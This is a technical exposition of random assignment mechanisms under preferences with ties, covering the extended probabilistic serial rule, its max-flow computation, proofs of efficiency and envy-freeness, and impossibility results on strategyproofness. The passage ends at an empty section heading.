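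Sometimes neither way of breaking a tie gives an efficient assignment. Suppose agent 1 reports {a,b} > c, agent 2 reports a > b > c and agent 3 reports b > a > c. If agent 1's tie is broken as a > b > c, she and agent 2 each eat half of a and then a sixth of b. Trading her a for agent 2's b would help agent 2 and leave her no worse off, so the assignment is inefficient. Breaking the tie as b > a > c causes the same problem with agent 3, and choosing between the two orders by coin toss leaves both trades possible. Agent 1 has to take 1/3 of each object, which leaves 2/3 of a for agent 2 and 2/3 of b for agent 3. She can eat a and b at half speed each, or eat a first and then b, as long as she ends up with 1/3 of each. A rule for ties therefore has to decide how much each agent gets from her indifference class before it decides which objects that amount comes from.

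### Two classes and the tightest group

Katta and Sethuraman first solve the dichotomous case, in which each agent cares only about the chance of getting an acceptable object. In their version, an agent receives either an acceptable object or nothing.

If three agents accept only two objects between them, their chances of getting an acceptable object cannot add up to more than 2. More generally, if Γ(Y) is the set of objects that at least one member of group Y accepts, the members of Y cannot all have a chance above |Γ(Y)|/|Y|. The rule finds the group with the smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1 or more, every agent can get an acceptable object for certain. Otherwise, each member of the group gets a chance equal to the ratio, which uses up all the objects the group accepts. The rule then removes the group and its objects and repeats the calculation for the remaining agents.

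Suppose agent 1 accepts only a, agent 2 accepts a and b, agent 3 accepts only b, and agent 4 accepts b and c. These are the ratios for some of the groups:

| Group | Objects its members accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | a, b | 1 |
| 3, 4 | b, c | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b | 2/3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | a, b, c | 3/4 |

The tightest group is agents 1, 2 and 3, and each of them gets an acceptable object with probability 2/3. Agent 1 takes 2/3 of a, agent 3 takes 2/3 of b, and agent 2 takes the remaining third of each. Only c is left for agent 4, and she gets it with probability 1.

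If several groups have the smallest ratio v, the rule takes the largest, which is unique because the union of two such groups X and Y also has ratio v. Any object that a member of X∩Y accepts is in both Γ(X) and Γ(Y), so |Γ(X∪Y)| is at most |Γ(X)| + |Γ(Y)| − |Γ(X∩Y)|. Since |Γ(X)| = v|X|, |Γ(Y)| = v|Y| and |Γ(X∩Y)| ≥ v|X∩Y|, |Γ(X∪Y)| is at most v|X∪Y|.

### Finding the group with a flow

A hundred agents form about 10^30 groups, so a program cannot check them one at a time. Katta and Sethuraman turn the search into a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can flow through a network of pipes from a source to a sink. A pipe of capacity λ runs from the source to each agent, a pipe of unlimited capacity from each agent to each object she accepts, and a pipe of capacity 1 from each object to the sink. The flow from an agent to an object is the probability that she gets it.

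The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink. To separate them cheaply, choose a group Y whose supply pipes stay in place. Then we must remove the outlet of every object that Y accepts, and the supply pipes of all the other agents. For n agents this costs

λ × (n − |Y|) + |Γ(Y)|.

Every agent can receive her full λ exactly when no such cut has capacity less than λn, that is, when λ is at most |Γ(Y)|/|Y| for every group Y. As λ rises from 0, everybody's demand can be met until λ reaches the smallest of these ratios. The flow at that point gives the assignment for the group with the smallest ratio. In the example, the full demand is 4λ and the cut for agents 1, 2 and 3 has capacity λ + 2, so the two are equal at λ = 2/3. Katta and Sethuraman use an algorithm by Gallo, Grigoriadis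 and Tarjan to find this breakpoint and the group.

### What the two-class rule guarantees

The rule makes the lowest of the agents' chances as high as possible, then the second-lowest as high as possible given the lowest, and so on. This is because the first group already has everything its members accept, so one member can gain only if another falls below the group's ratio. The same holds for each later group once the earlier ones have their shares. The rule is therefore SD-efficient, since an assignment that raised one agent's chance without lowering anyone else's would do better by this criterion.

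RSD does not have this property. Suppose agent 1 accepts only a, agent 2 accepts a and b, and agents 3 and 4 accept only b. RSD gives agents 1 and 2 a 7/12 chance each and agents 3 and 4 a 5/12 chance each. Katta and Sethuraman's rule gives everyone 1/2 by letting agents 1 and 2 share a. *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences* studies a two-sided version, in which people on both sides judge each other acceptable or not. It finds that the random matching that equalizes the chances as far as possible is Lorenz dominant, meaning that for every k, the sum of the k lowest chances is at least as large as under any other random matching.

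No agent envies another under the two-class rule. Agents in groups before hers have a lower total chance of getting anything, and agents in later groups hold nothing she accepts, because her own group used it all up.

The rule is also group-strategyproof, which means that no coalition can misreport in a way that helps one of its members and hurts none of them. Suppose that some coalition managed this, and that an agent in the tightest group X, with ratio v, gained. The members of X can only share the objects in Γ(X), so some of them must fall below v. Call these losers W. They are truthful, since members of the coalition do not lose. The rule serves W before the rest of X, whose chances are at least v, so the rest of X gets nothing from Γ(W). One of them has more than v, so

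|Γ(X)| − |Γ(W)| > v × (|X| − |W|).

Since |Γ(X)| = v|X|, this gives |Γ(W)| < v|W|, so W has a smaller ratio than X, which is impossible. Once nobody in X can gain, the same argument applies to the next group, and so on.

This theorem depends on leaving unrequested objects unassigned. Suppose agents 1 and 2 accept a and b and agent 3 accepts only a, so each has a 2/3 chance of getting an acceptable object. If agents 1 and 2 both claim to accept only a, each of the three gets a third of a, and b is left over. A college that must house everyone might then hand out b in order of agent number. Agent 1 would get 2/3 of b and be certain of a room she likes, and agent 2 would get the last third of b and still have a 2/3 chance.

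### The extended rule, phase by phase

Extended probabilistic serial (EPS) handles rankings with any number of classes by repeating the same flow calculation. Each agent has a claim, the probability she has earned from her current best class but not yet received. All claims start at 0. Each phase has four steps.

1. Every agent points to all the remaining objects in her best remaining class.
2. The pipe from the source to each agent gets capacity equal to her claim plus λ, and λ rises from 0 until some group uses up all the objects it points to.
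3. The members of that group receive their claims plus λ from those objects. The objects leave the problem and the members' claims return to 0.
4. Every other agent adds λ to her claim and carries it forward to the next phase.

The cut argument gives the breakpoint. For a group Y, Γ(Y) is now the set of objects that its members point to. The group demands the sum of its members' claims plus λ|Y|, so λ stops at the minimum over all groups Y of (|Γ(Y)| − the sum of the claims of Y)/|Y|.

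On the running profile, with reports {a,b} > c, a > b > c and a > c > b, EPS takes three phases.

| Phase | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | λ | What the agents receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | points to a and b, claim 0 | points to a, claim 0 | points to a, claim 0 | 1/2 | agents 2 and 3 get 1/2 of a each |
| 2 | points to b, claim 1/2 | points to b, claim 0 | points to c, claim 0 | 1/4 | agent 1 gets 3/4 of b, agent 2 gets 1/4 |
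| 3 | points to c, claim 0 | points to c, claim 0 | points to c, claim 1/4 | 1/4 | agents 1 and 2 get 1/4 of c each, agent 3 gets 1/2 |

The result is the same matrix that plain PS gave for the stored ranking b > a > c. In phase 1, agents 2 and 3 are the tightest group, with one object for two agents. Agent 1 also points to a but gets none of it, so her claim of 1/2 must be met from b. In phase 2, that claim uses 1/2 of b, and agents 1 and 2 eat the rest at equal speed, so 1/2 + 2λ = 1.

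The remaining objects can always cover the claims that agents carry forward. At the breakpoint, a single flow serves all agents, and the tightest group uses up all of its objects, so the flow to everyone else must come from objects that stay in the problem. An agent outside the group therefore always has at least one object left in her class.

If nobody reports a tie, each agent points to one object and the phases are the same as in plain PS. If every agent has two indifference classes, EPS gives each agent the same chance of getting an acceptable object as the two-class rule does.

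### Why the outcome is envy-free and efficient

The running total of the λ values, T, serves as time and goes from 0 to 1. At time T, the amount an agent has received plus her current claim equals T.

To prove SD-envy-freeness, let T be the time when the last object in agent i's k best classes runs out. Until then i collects only from these classes, so her total Fk equals T. Any other agent has received at most T by that time and gets nothing from these classes afterward, so her total from them is at most T. Since this holds for every k, i does not envy her. In the running profile, a runs out at 1/2 and b at 3/4, which are agent 2's F1 and F2.

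An assignment fails to be SD-efficient only if its links contain a cycle with a strict link, where x → y means that someone who holds y ranks x at least as high. Suppose agent i holds y. She received it in the phase that used up her best remaining objects. Any object she likes as much as y had run out by the end of that phase, and any object she strictly prefers had run out in an earlier phase. So following a link backwards, from y to x, never leads to a later phase, and leads to an earlier one if the link is strict. A cycle returns to the object it started from, so it cannot contain a strict link, and the assignment is SD-efficient.

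The computation is modest. There are at most n phases, since at least one object leaves in each, and each phase needs one flow calculation. Katta and Sethuraman give the running time of that calculation as O(NM log(N²/M)) for a network with N nodes and M pipes. For 100 agents and 100 objects, that is a few million steps per phase, up to a constant factor, even if every agent is indifferent among all the objects. The college can therefore compute every student's exact chances, whereas doing so under RSD is #P-complete.

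### Totals without a unique matrix

EPS fixes how much each agent gets from each of her indifference classes, but not always which objects that amount comes from. Suppose agents 1 and 2 report {a,c} > b and agent 3 reports a > b > c. In the first phase, all three agents compete for a and c, so each gets 2/3 from her best class. Agent 3 takes 2/3 of a, and agents 1 and 2 share c and the last third of a. In the second phase, each agent gets a third of b. Agents 1 and 2 can divide the last third of a in any proportion, with c making up the rest of each agent's 2/3.

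| | a | b | c | | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The flow algorithm returns one of the possible matrices, and which one may depend on an arbitrary detail such as the order of the agents in the file. The proofs above use only the times at which objects run out and the amounts that agents have received by then, so every matrix that EPS allows is SD-efficient and SD-envy-free. Because EPS can allow several matrices, researchers call it a correspondence, a rule that returns a set of matrices. Averaging the rows of agents with the same report gives the matrix on the left.

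### Unequal eating speeds

EPS can also let agents eat at different speeds. An agent's speed may vary over time, as long as she eats exactly one unit in total between time 0 and time 1. The algorithm changes only in that each agent's pipe widens at her own speed. The result is still SD-efficient, because the proof depends only on the order in which objects run out. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that this method generates every SD-efficient assignment when rankings are strict. Katta and Sethuraman state the same for rankings with ties but omit the proof, calling it straightforward.

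One way to prove it is to start from an SD-efficient matrix P and group the objects by their links, as in the proof of the welfare theorem, so that all links inside a group are weak. The groups are then ordered so that every link between two groups runs from an earlier one to a later one. With m groups, the time from 0 to 1 is divided into m equal intervals, and in the g-th interval each agent eats at a rate of m times her total probability, under P, of getting an object in group g.

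Suppose an agent holds an object y from group g. Objects she strictly prefers to y are in earlier groups, so they have run out, and objects she ranks equal to y are in group g or earlier. The remaining objects in her best available class are therefore all in group g. The total demand of the agents who eat during this interval equals the amount in the group, and P gives an allocation that meets it. Every agent ends up with the same total from each of her indifference classes as under P.

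The RSD matrix for the running profile, with rows (0, 5/6, 1/6), (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), is SD-efficient, so suitable speeds must produce it. The objects run out in the order a, b, c, and these speeds work:

| | Time 0 to 1/3 | Time 1/3 to 2/3 | Time 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 5/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

Agent 1 waits while the others finish a, and then eats five times as fast as agent 2 when they share b. Equal speeds are needed only for fairness. A fixed-order serial dictatorship is the extreme case of unequal speeds, in which each agent eats her whole unit before the next one starts.

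### What singles out the extended rule

SD-efficiency and SD-envy-freeness together determine the outcome for the running profile, but not for every profile. When agents 1 and 2 report {a,c} > b and agent 3 reports a > b > c, the matrix from the section on envy, with rows (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) twice and (1/3, 2/3, 0), also satisfies both properties. It gives agents 1 and 2 an object from their best class with probability 5/6, but agent 3 her favourite with probability only 1/3. Under EPS, each of these probabilities is 2/3.

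*The extended serial correspondence on a rich preference domain* (2014) identifies classes of profiles, with a rich variety of reported rankings, in which this cannot happen. On these profiles, an assignment matrix is an EPS outcome exactly when it is SD-efficient and SD-envy-free. For arbitrary profiles with ties, Heo and Yılmaz add a third condition, limited invariance, which restricts how the outcome may change when an agent changes part of her ranking. Under EPS, how an agent ranks objects below her k best classes has no effect on what happens before those classes run out.

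Heo and Yılmaz also prove a characterization that is easier to check by hand, based on two conditions, ordinal fairness and non-wastefulness. They adapt it from *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, by Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues, which assumes strict rankings. For an agent i and an object x, let F(i, x) be i's total probability of getting an object she likes at least as much as x. An assignment is ordinally fair if, whenever agent i has a positive chance of x, F(i, x) is no greater than F(j, x) for every other agent j.

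The matrix with 5/6 and 1/3 fails this test because agent 1 has a positive chance of a and F(1, a) = 5/6, while F(3, a) = 1/3. The matrix that plain PS produces for the running profile when the software stores a > b > c also fails, because agent 1 again has a positive chance of a and F(1, a) = 5/6, while F(2, a) = 1/3. Checking ordinal fairness therefore reveals an inefficiency caused by a badly broken tie.

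EPS passes because an agent who receives x has a total F(i, x) equal to the time when x runs out. Until then, all other agents are also collecting objects they like at least as much as x, so none of their totals can be lower.

Non-wastefulness requires that no agent with a positive chance of x prefers an object that is partly unassigned. Assigning nothing is ordinally fair but wasteful, and Zhan (2023), in *A Simple Characterization of Assignment Mechanisms on Set Constraints*, reports that neither condition implies the other. (Zhan uses "EPS" for a different extension, in which the supply of each object is flexible.) When the college must assign every room in full, every assignment is non-wasteful, and ordinal fairness alone identifies the EPS outcomes. An organiser can therefore check a finished matrix without a flow calculation. For each room, all students with a positive chance of it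 must have the same total probability of getting that room or one they like at least as much, and no other student may have a lower total.

Bogomolnaia (2015), in *Random assignment*, gives a different description of the EPS outcome that doesn't involve eating. For each assignment, the totals Fk of all agents form one list, sorted from lowest to highest. One assignment beats another in the leximin order if its lowest total is higher or, when the lowest totals are equal, if the next lowest is higher, and so on. The EPS outcome is the only one that comes first in this order, up to welfare equivalence. These are the sorted lists for the running profile, leaving out each agent's last total, which is always 1.

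| Rule | Totals from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| EPS | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1 |
| RSD | 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 1 |
| Plain PS with agent 1's tie stored as a > b > c | 1/3, 1/3, 5/6, 5/6, 1 |

EPS and RSD have the same two lowest totals, but EPS has a higher third-lowest total. With two classes, Bogomolnaia's result is Katta and Sethuraman's theorem about the worst-off agents. It also covers ties and objects that come in fractional amounts. It treats an agent's chance of her best class and her chance of her best three classes equally, which is a value judgement. A planner who cared mainly about sparing people their last choice might weigh them differently.

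Bogomolnaia also characterizes PS as the only rule that is SD-efficient, SD-envy-free and strategyproof for agents who compare lotteries lexicographically, best class first. This characterization cannot extend to all weak orders, because agent 1 in the running profile can raise her chance of her best class by breaking her tie, as described in the section on strategyproofness.

### Linear programs and extra constraints

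The leximin description suggests another way to compute the outcome. *Constrained Serial Rule on the Full Preference Domain* (Shende, 2020) develops it for assignments that must satisfy additional constraints, such as a college's limit on how many first-year students live in one building. Each agent's threshold starts at her best class. A linear program finds the assignment that maximizes the lowest total probability any agent gets from her best class down to her threshold. The rule then finds a minimal set of agents who alone would keep the maximum at that value. It guarantees them this total, lowers their thresholds by one class and solves the program again, repeating until the maximum reaches 1.

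For the running profile without constraints, the successive maxima are 1/2, 3/4 and 1, the times at which EPS finishes a, b and c. Agents 2 and 3 are the bottleneck in the first round, and agents 1 and 2 in the second. Shende shows that the two rules coincide when there are no extra constraints. Solving the linear programs is slower than the flow calculation but still takes polynomial time. It can require up to n + 1 programs per round and as many rounds as there are agent-object pairs.

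Constraints require the rule to look ahead. In Shende's example, agent 1 reports a > b > c, agent 2 reports {a,b} > c and agent 3 reports c > b > a. Without constraints everyone can have an object from her best class. Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 may have at most half of a between them and must take at least half of c. The rule gives this matrix:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
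| Agent 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Agent 3 must stop after eating half of c, and her next choice is b. If she started eating b, she could no longer take the half of a that the others are not allowed to have, and the assignment could not be completed. The linear program avoids this by requiring a complete feasible assignment in every round. Its constraints limit agent 3's total for c and b to 1/2, so she moves on to a.

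Shende proves that the outcome is SD-efficient among the assignments that satisfy the constraints. Envy-freeness is guaranteed only between agents whom the constraints treat alike, such as agents 1 and 2 here, because a constraint that singles out one agent can make envy unavoidable.

With constraints, a matrix may also be impossible to carry out. Suppose one agent faces three objects, and her combined chance of getting either of any two may not exceed 2/3. Giving her each object with probability 1/3 satisfies all the constraints, but whichever object she draws, some two objects then have a combined probability of 1. Shende points to a family of quotas, identified by Budish, Che and colleagues, for which a suitable lottery always exists. The quotas must split into two collections, and within each collection, any two quotas must cover sets of agent–object pairs that are either disjoint or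 nested.

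## What becomes impossible when ties are allowed

When nobody reports a tie, probabilistic serial (PS) is SD-efficient, SD-envy-free and weakly strategyproof. Its extension to ties, EPS, is still SD-efficient and SD-envy-free, but it is not weakly strategyproof, because agent 1 in the running profile can gain by hiding her tie. Katta and Sethuraman proved that with three or more agents who may report ties, no SD-efficient and SD-envy-free rule is even weakly strategyproof.

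### Two profiles and a gain of 1/12

The proof uses only the running profile, with reports {a,b} > c, a > b > c and a > c > b, and the profile in which agent 1 reports a > b > c instead. For each profile, only one matrix is both efficient and envy-free. The table lists the chances of receiving a, b and c.

| | Agent 1 reports {a,b} > c | Agent 1 reports a > b > c |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
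| Agent 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

In the running profile, an efficient assignment never gives a to agent 1 or b to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 both like a best, so envy-freeness requires that each get it with probability 1/2. Agent 3 then gets c with probability 1/2. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a and b above c, so to avoid envy they must have equal total chances of a and b. They therefore also have equal chances of c, which are 1/4 each.

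If agent 1 reports a > b > c, all three agents like a best and each gets it with probability 1/3. Agent 3 still never gets b, so she gets c with probability 2/3, and agents 1 and 2 split the remaining 1/3 probability of c.

Agent 1's chance of getting a or b has risen from 3/4 to 5/6. Under her true ranking, only this chance matters to her, so the second lottery strictly dominates the first. Her expected utility rises by 1/12 of the difference in utility between her two indifference classes.

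The gain comes from agent 3's share of a. Agents 1 and 2 always split equally whatever agent 3 leaves of a and b. When agent 1 truthfully reports a tie between a and b, only agents 2 and 3 compete for a, and agent 3 gets half of it. When agent 1 also competes for a, agent 3 gets only a third, which leaves 5/3 objects for agents 1 and 2 instead of 3/2. Agent 3 is therefore worse off under every utility function that fits her ranking.

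To extend the proof to more agents, we give each new agent a favourite object of her own, which agents 1 to 3 rank below a, b and c. Every efficient assignment then gives the new agents their favourites. Otherwise, some new agent would want her favourite from whoever holds it. That holder is either another new agent, who wants her own favourite, or one of agents 1 to 3, who would rather have the a, b or c that a new agent holds. Following these wishes eventually leads to a cycle of agents who would all gain by trading, so the assignment is not efficient. Agents 1 to 3 therefore share a, b and c, as before.

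Katta and Sethuraman state the theorem for SD-efficiency, but ex post efficiency is enough, since the proof uses efficiency only to rule out certain objects for certain agents. Random serial dictatorship (RSD) avoids the contradiction because it is not envy-free. It gives agent 1 a 5/6 chance of receiving a or b under either report.

### Why ties make weak strategyproofness more demanding

For an agent with two indifference classes, weak strategyproofness is as demanding as strong strategyproofness. Such agents do not exist when all preferences are strict and there are three or more objects.

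On the full domain, an agent may rank any set S of objects as her best class, with all other objects tied below it. A weakly strategyproof rule must then give her at least as high a probability of getting an object from S when she reports this ranking as when she reports any other. So on the full domain, even weak strategyproofness imposes some of the requirements of strong strategyproofness.

Katta and Sethuraman's rule for the case where every agent has just two indifference classes is efficient, envy-free and strategyproof. The conflict in their theorem arises because agent 1, who has two classes, competes with agents who have three.

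### No efficient extension of probabilistic serial

An extension of PS is a rule that returns the same matrix as PS whenever nobody reports a tie. Aziz and colleagues proved that, for three or more agents, no extension of PS is both ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof. Katta and Sethuraman's theorem had left open whether an extension could have both properties by giving up envy-freeness when agents report ties. The theorem by Aziz and colleagues parallels a result by Brandl and two co-authors on random dictatorship in voting.

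In their proof, agent 1 reports a > b > c, agent 2 reports a > c > b, and only agent 3's report varies. When she reports the tie, the profile is the running profile with the agents renumbered.

| Agent 3's report | Her chances of a, b, c | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | PS |
| b > c > a | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | PS |
| {a,b} > c | 0, y, 1 − y | efficiency |

In the last row, efficiency rules out giving her a, as it did for agent 1 in the running profile, so the only unknown is y, her probability of getting b.

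Suppose first that her true ranking is {a,b} > c. She could get a or b with probability 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 by reporting a > b > c. Weak strategyproofness therefore requires y to be at least 5/6.

Now suppose her true ranking is b > c > a. If she reports it truthfully, she gets b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she reports {a,b} > c instead, she gets b with probability at least 5/6 and still never gets a. This lottery strictly dominates the truthful one, so the rule is not weakly strategyproof.

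An agent with a tie gains by hiding it if y is below 5/6, and an agent without a tie gains by reporting a false one if y is above 3/4, so no value of y prevents both lies. EPS sets y to 3/4, which prevents the second lie but not the first. The proof again extends to larger problems by adding agents who each have a different favourite, because under PS they eat only that favourite from start to finish.

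### What agreeing with PS assumes

The theorem includes no fairness condition, not even equal treatment of equals, and Aziz and colleagues call it startling for that reason. However, PS is a fair rule, and the numbers 5/6 and 3/4 come from its equal eating speeds. A serial dictatorship in a fixed order, with ties kept open until the end, is ex post efficient and strategyproof, but it is not a counterexample because it does not agree with PS.

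The proof uses PS at only two profiles. In the first, where agents 1 and 3 both report a > b > c, efficiency and equal treatment alone allow agent 3's total chance of a and b to be anything between 1/2 and 1, and PS sets it to 5/6. In the second, where agent 3 reports b > c > a, RSD gives her b with probability 5/6, while PS gives it to her with probability 3/4. With RSD's value there, setting y to 5/6 makes both lies unprofitable, so a rule can avoid the contradiction by departing from PS at that one strict profile.

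The argument also works with envy-freeness in place of PS. Nesterov's proof, described in the section on strategyproofness, used the same agents 1 and 2, with agent 3 reporting either a > b > c or b > a > c. At both profiles, ex post efficiency and SD-envy-freeness determine the whole matrix, and agent 3's lotteries are again (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). If her true ranking is b > a > c, falsely reporting the tie gives her b with probability at least 5/6, and this lottery strictly dominates the one she gets by reporting truthfully. So any rule for all weak orders that is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof must violate SD-envy-freeness at some profile without ties. This strengthens Katta and Sethuraman's theorem, which assumes envy-freeness at every profile.

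The simplest extension of PS gives up efficiency and can still be manipulated. If we break every tie in favour of b and then run PS, agent 1 in the running profile can raise her chance of getting a or b from 3/4 to 5/6 by reporting a > b > c. Breaking every tie in favour of a causes the same problem in the profile with a and b exchanged.

### When everyone agrees on the order

Most impossibility proofs rely on agents with different tastes. Sethuraman and Ye show that ties lead to impossibilities even in the uniform domain, where all agents share one order of the objects.

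Katta and Sethuraman's proof also works on the uniform domain if agent 3 reports a > {b,c} instead of a > c > b, so that her report fits the common order. She still never gets b in an efficient assignment, because whoever holds c would rather have b and she would not mind swapping. The remaining steps and the two matrices are unchanged, and agent 1 can again raise her chance of getting a or b from 3/4 to 5/6 by hiding her tie. Therefore, for three or more agents, no ex post efficient and SD-envy-free rule is weakly strategyproof on the uniform domain.

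Adding agents takes a different construction, because a new agent cannot have her own favourite when everyone shares one order. For every j above 3, Sethuraman and Ye make agent j indifferent among the first j objects and strict about the rest. Everyone except the last agent ranks the last object strictly last. If one of them held it, swapping with the last agent would make the holder better off and leave the last agent no worse off. The last agent therefore gets the last object, and the same argument then applies to the next agent down.

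Bogomolnaia and Moulin had studied the nearest case without such ties, in which agents need time slots for their jobs. All agents prefer earlier slots and differ only in their deadlines, after which every slot is equally worthless, so the only ties are among worthless slots. In this case, by contrast, PS is the only strategyproof rule that is SD-efficient and treats equals equally, and its outcome is the only one that is both SD-efficient and SD-envy-free. PS is strategyproof here because every agent eats the earliest remaining slot until her deadline, so a false deadline can only make her stop too early or go on to eat worthless slots.

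Neither result holds when agents may place ties anywhere in the common order. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 report a > {b,c} > d, and agents 3 and 4 report {a,b} > c > d. EPS gives agents 1 and 2 the lottery (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) and agents 3 and 4 the lottery (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Another assignment gives agents 1 and 2 (1/4, 0, 1/2, 1/4) and agents 3 and 4 (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4). It is also SD-efficient and SD-envy-free, but it is better for agents 3 and 4 and worse for agents 1 and 2.

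Sethuraman and Ye's second theorem concerns strategyproofness in its strong form. With four or more agents, no strategyproof rule on the uniform domain is SD-efficient and treats equals equally. The proof for four agents uses three rankings:

- N (no tie): a > b > c > d
- T (top tie): {a,b} > c > d
- M (middle tie): a > {b,c} > d

Under strategyproofness, when an agent changes her report, her total chance of getting an object in any top set shared by both reports must stay the same. All three rankings put d alone in last place, and everybody's chance of d stays at 1/4 in each step below. An agent who switches from N to T also keeps her total chance of getting a or b, and therefore her chance of c. An agent who switches from N to M keeps her chance of a.

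| Reports of agents 1 to 4 | Chances of a | Chances of c |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N, N | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| N, N, N, T | agents 1, 2 and 3: 1/3 | 1/4 each |
| N, N, T, T | agents 1 and 2: 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| T, N, T, T | agent 2: 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| N, M, N, N | agent 2: 1/4 | agent 2: 1/2; others: 1/6 |
| N, M, N, T | agent 2: 1/3 | agent 2: 5/12; agent 4: 1/6; agents 1 and 3: 5/24 |
| N, M, T, T | agent 2: 1/2 | agent 2: 1/4; agents 3 and 4: 5/24; agent 1: 1/3 |
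| T, M, T, T | agent 2: 1/2 | agent 2: 1/4; agents 1, 3 and 4: 1/3 |

In the first four rows, agents switch from N to T one at a time. Each agent who switches keeps her chance of c, and equal treatment gives the remaining chances of c. Efficiency then determines who gets a. In the second row, agent 4 cannot hold any of a, because another agent would then hold some of b and would trade it for a. In the third row, agents 3 and 4 each have a total of 1/2 for {a,b}, and by the same argument all of it is b. In the fourth row, the three agents who report T have a combined total of 3/2 for {a,b}, which is more than all of b. At least one of them therefore holds some of a, so agent 2 cannot hold any of b, and her total of 1/2 is all a.

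The last four rows repeat the first four in order, except that agent 2 reports M instead of N. Her chance of a stays the same. She never gets b, because if she did, someone else would hold c and would swap. Her chance of c is therefore 3/4 minus her chance of a.

The other three agents then switch to T one at a time, and each keeps her chance of c when she switches. In the sixth row, agent 4 switches and keeps 1/6, and agents 1 and 3 split the remaining 5/12. In the seventh, agent 3 switches and keeps 5/24, agent 4 has the same ranking and so the same chance, and agent 1 gets what is left, 1/3. In the last row, agent 1 switches and keeps 1/3, and agents 3 and 4 must match her. The chances of c in that row add up to 1/4 + 3 × 1/3 = 5/4, which is impossible.

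RSD is strategyproof and treats equals equally, so it must violate SD-efficiency at some uniform profile with four agents.

### Equal treatment in place of envy-freeness

All the theorems so far assume envy-freeness, agreement with PS or strong strategyproofness. They leave open whether an SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof rule for rankings with ties can treat equals equally. Aziz and colleagues asked this in 2016 and 2017 about anonymous rules, which always treat equals equally. In June 2026, Becker and colleagues conjectured that no SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof rule can do so when ties are allowed. A proof would also rule out anonymous rules with these properties.

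The conjecture can hold only for four or more agents. With three agents, ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency coincide even when agents report ties, so RSD is SD-efficient. It is also strategyproof and treats equals equally. Any proof must therefore use larger profiles than this section's first two theorems do.

Known theorems restrict what a counterexample with four or more agents could look like. By Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem, it could not be strategyproof in the strong sense. It would have to differ from PS on some profile without ties, and it would have to cause SD-envy on some such profile. Aziz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that PS was the only known rule on the strict domain that is anonymous, SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof, so someone looking for a counterexample would first have to find a second such rule for strict rankings and then extend it to ties. The lack of known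 alternatives makes the conjecture plausible, though it is weak evidence if few people have searched for them.

Aziz and colleagues also mention an earlier theorem by Haris Aziz, which shows that when there are more objects than agents, no rule is anonymous, neutral (the names of the objects do not matter), SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof. This setting allows agents to receive several objects each. If each agent received only one, the theorem would also rule out such a rule for equal numbers of agents and objects, because adding dummy agents who are indifferent among all objects would extend that rule to the case with spare objects.

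Becker and colleagues also conjecture that, for strict rankings, equal treatment is incompatible with efficiency and strategyproofness when pairwise comparison replaces stochastic dominance.

### Why a theorem about voting does not settle it

*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* answers a closely related question about voting rules that turn voters' rankings, which may include ties, into a lottery over alternatives. With at least four voters and four alternatives, no such rule is anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof.

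An assignment problem can be treated as a vote over whole assignments. With three agents and three objects there are six assignments, and an agent who reports {a,b} > c becomes a voter who likes four of them equally and the other two less. A voting rule with the four properties would therefore give an assignment rule with the same properties. The theorem shows that no such voting rule exists, but an assignment rule needs the properties only on votes that come from assignment problems, so the impossibility need not hold for assignment.

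The votes in the proof do not come from assignment problems. One starting profile, for example, has four voters and four alternatives w, x, y and z:

- voter 1: {w,y} > {x,z}
- voter 2: {x,z} > {w,y}
- voter 3: {w,z} > x > y
- voter 4: {x,y} > w > z

In the proof, voter 3 has an indifference class that contains only x. No agent can have such a class over assignments. With four agents and four objects, there are 24 assignments, and an agent receives any given object in six of them. She is indifferent among those six, so each of her classes has at least six members. The proof covers votes with more than four alternatives by placing the extra ones below the original four for every voter. This doesn't work for assignments, because no agent can rank exactly four of the 24 above the rest.

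The method might still transfer. The researchers wrote the four properties as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and gave them to a solver that can show that no solution exists. Four voters with 75 possible rankings each can submit 31,640,625 profiles, or 60,865 after merging those that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives. The solver found a contradiction within a small part of these, reached from one starting profile by short sequences of small lies. The contradiction uses 47 profiles, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. By their count, Katta and Sethuraman's proof needs only two profiles and Bogomolnaia and Moulin's eleven, so replacing envy-freeness and the strong form of strategyproofness with weaker conditions makes the proof much longer.

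Four agents can submit as many preference profiles over four objects as over four alternatives, but an assignment outcome is a 4 × 4 matrix with nine free entries instead of a lottery with three. The paper lists the assignment case as a desirable extension.

### A withdrawn proof of the opposite

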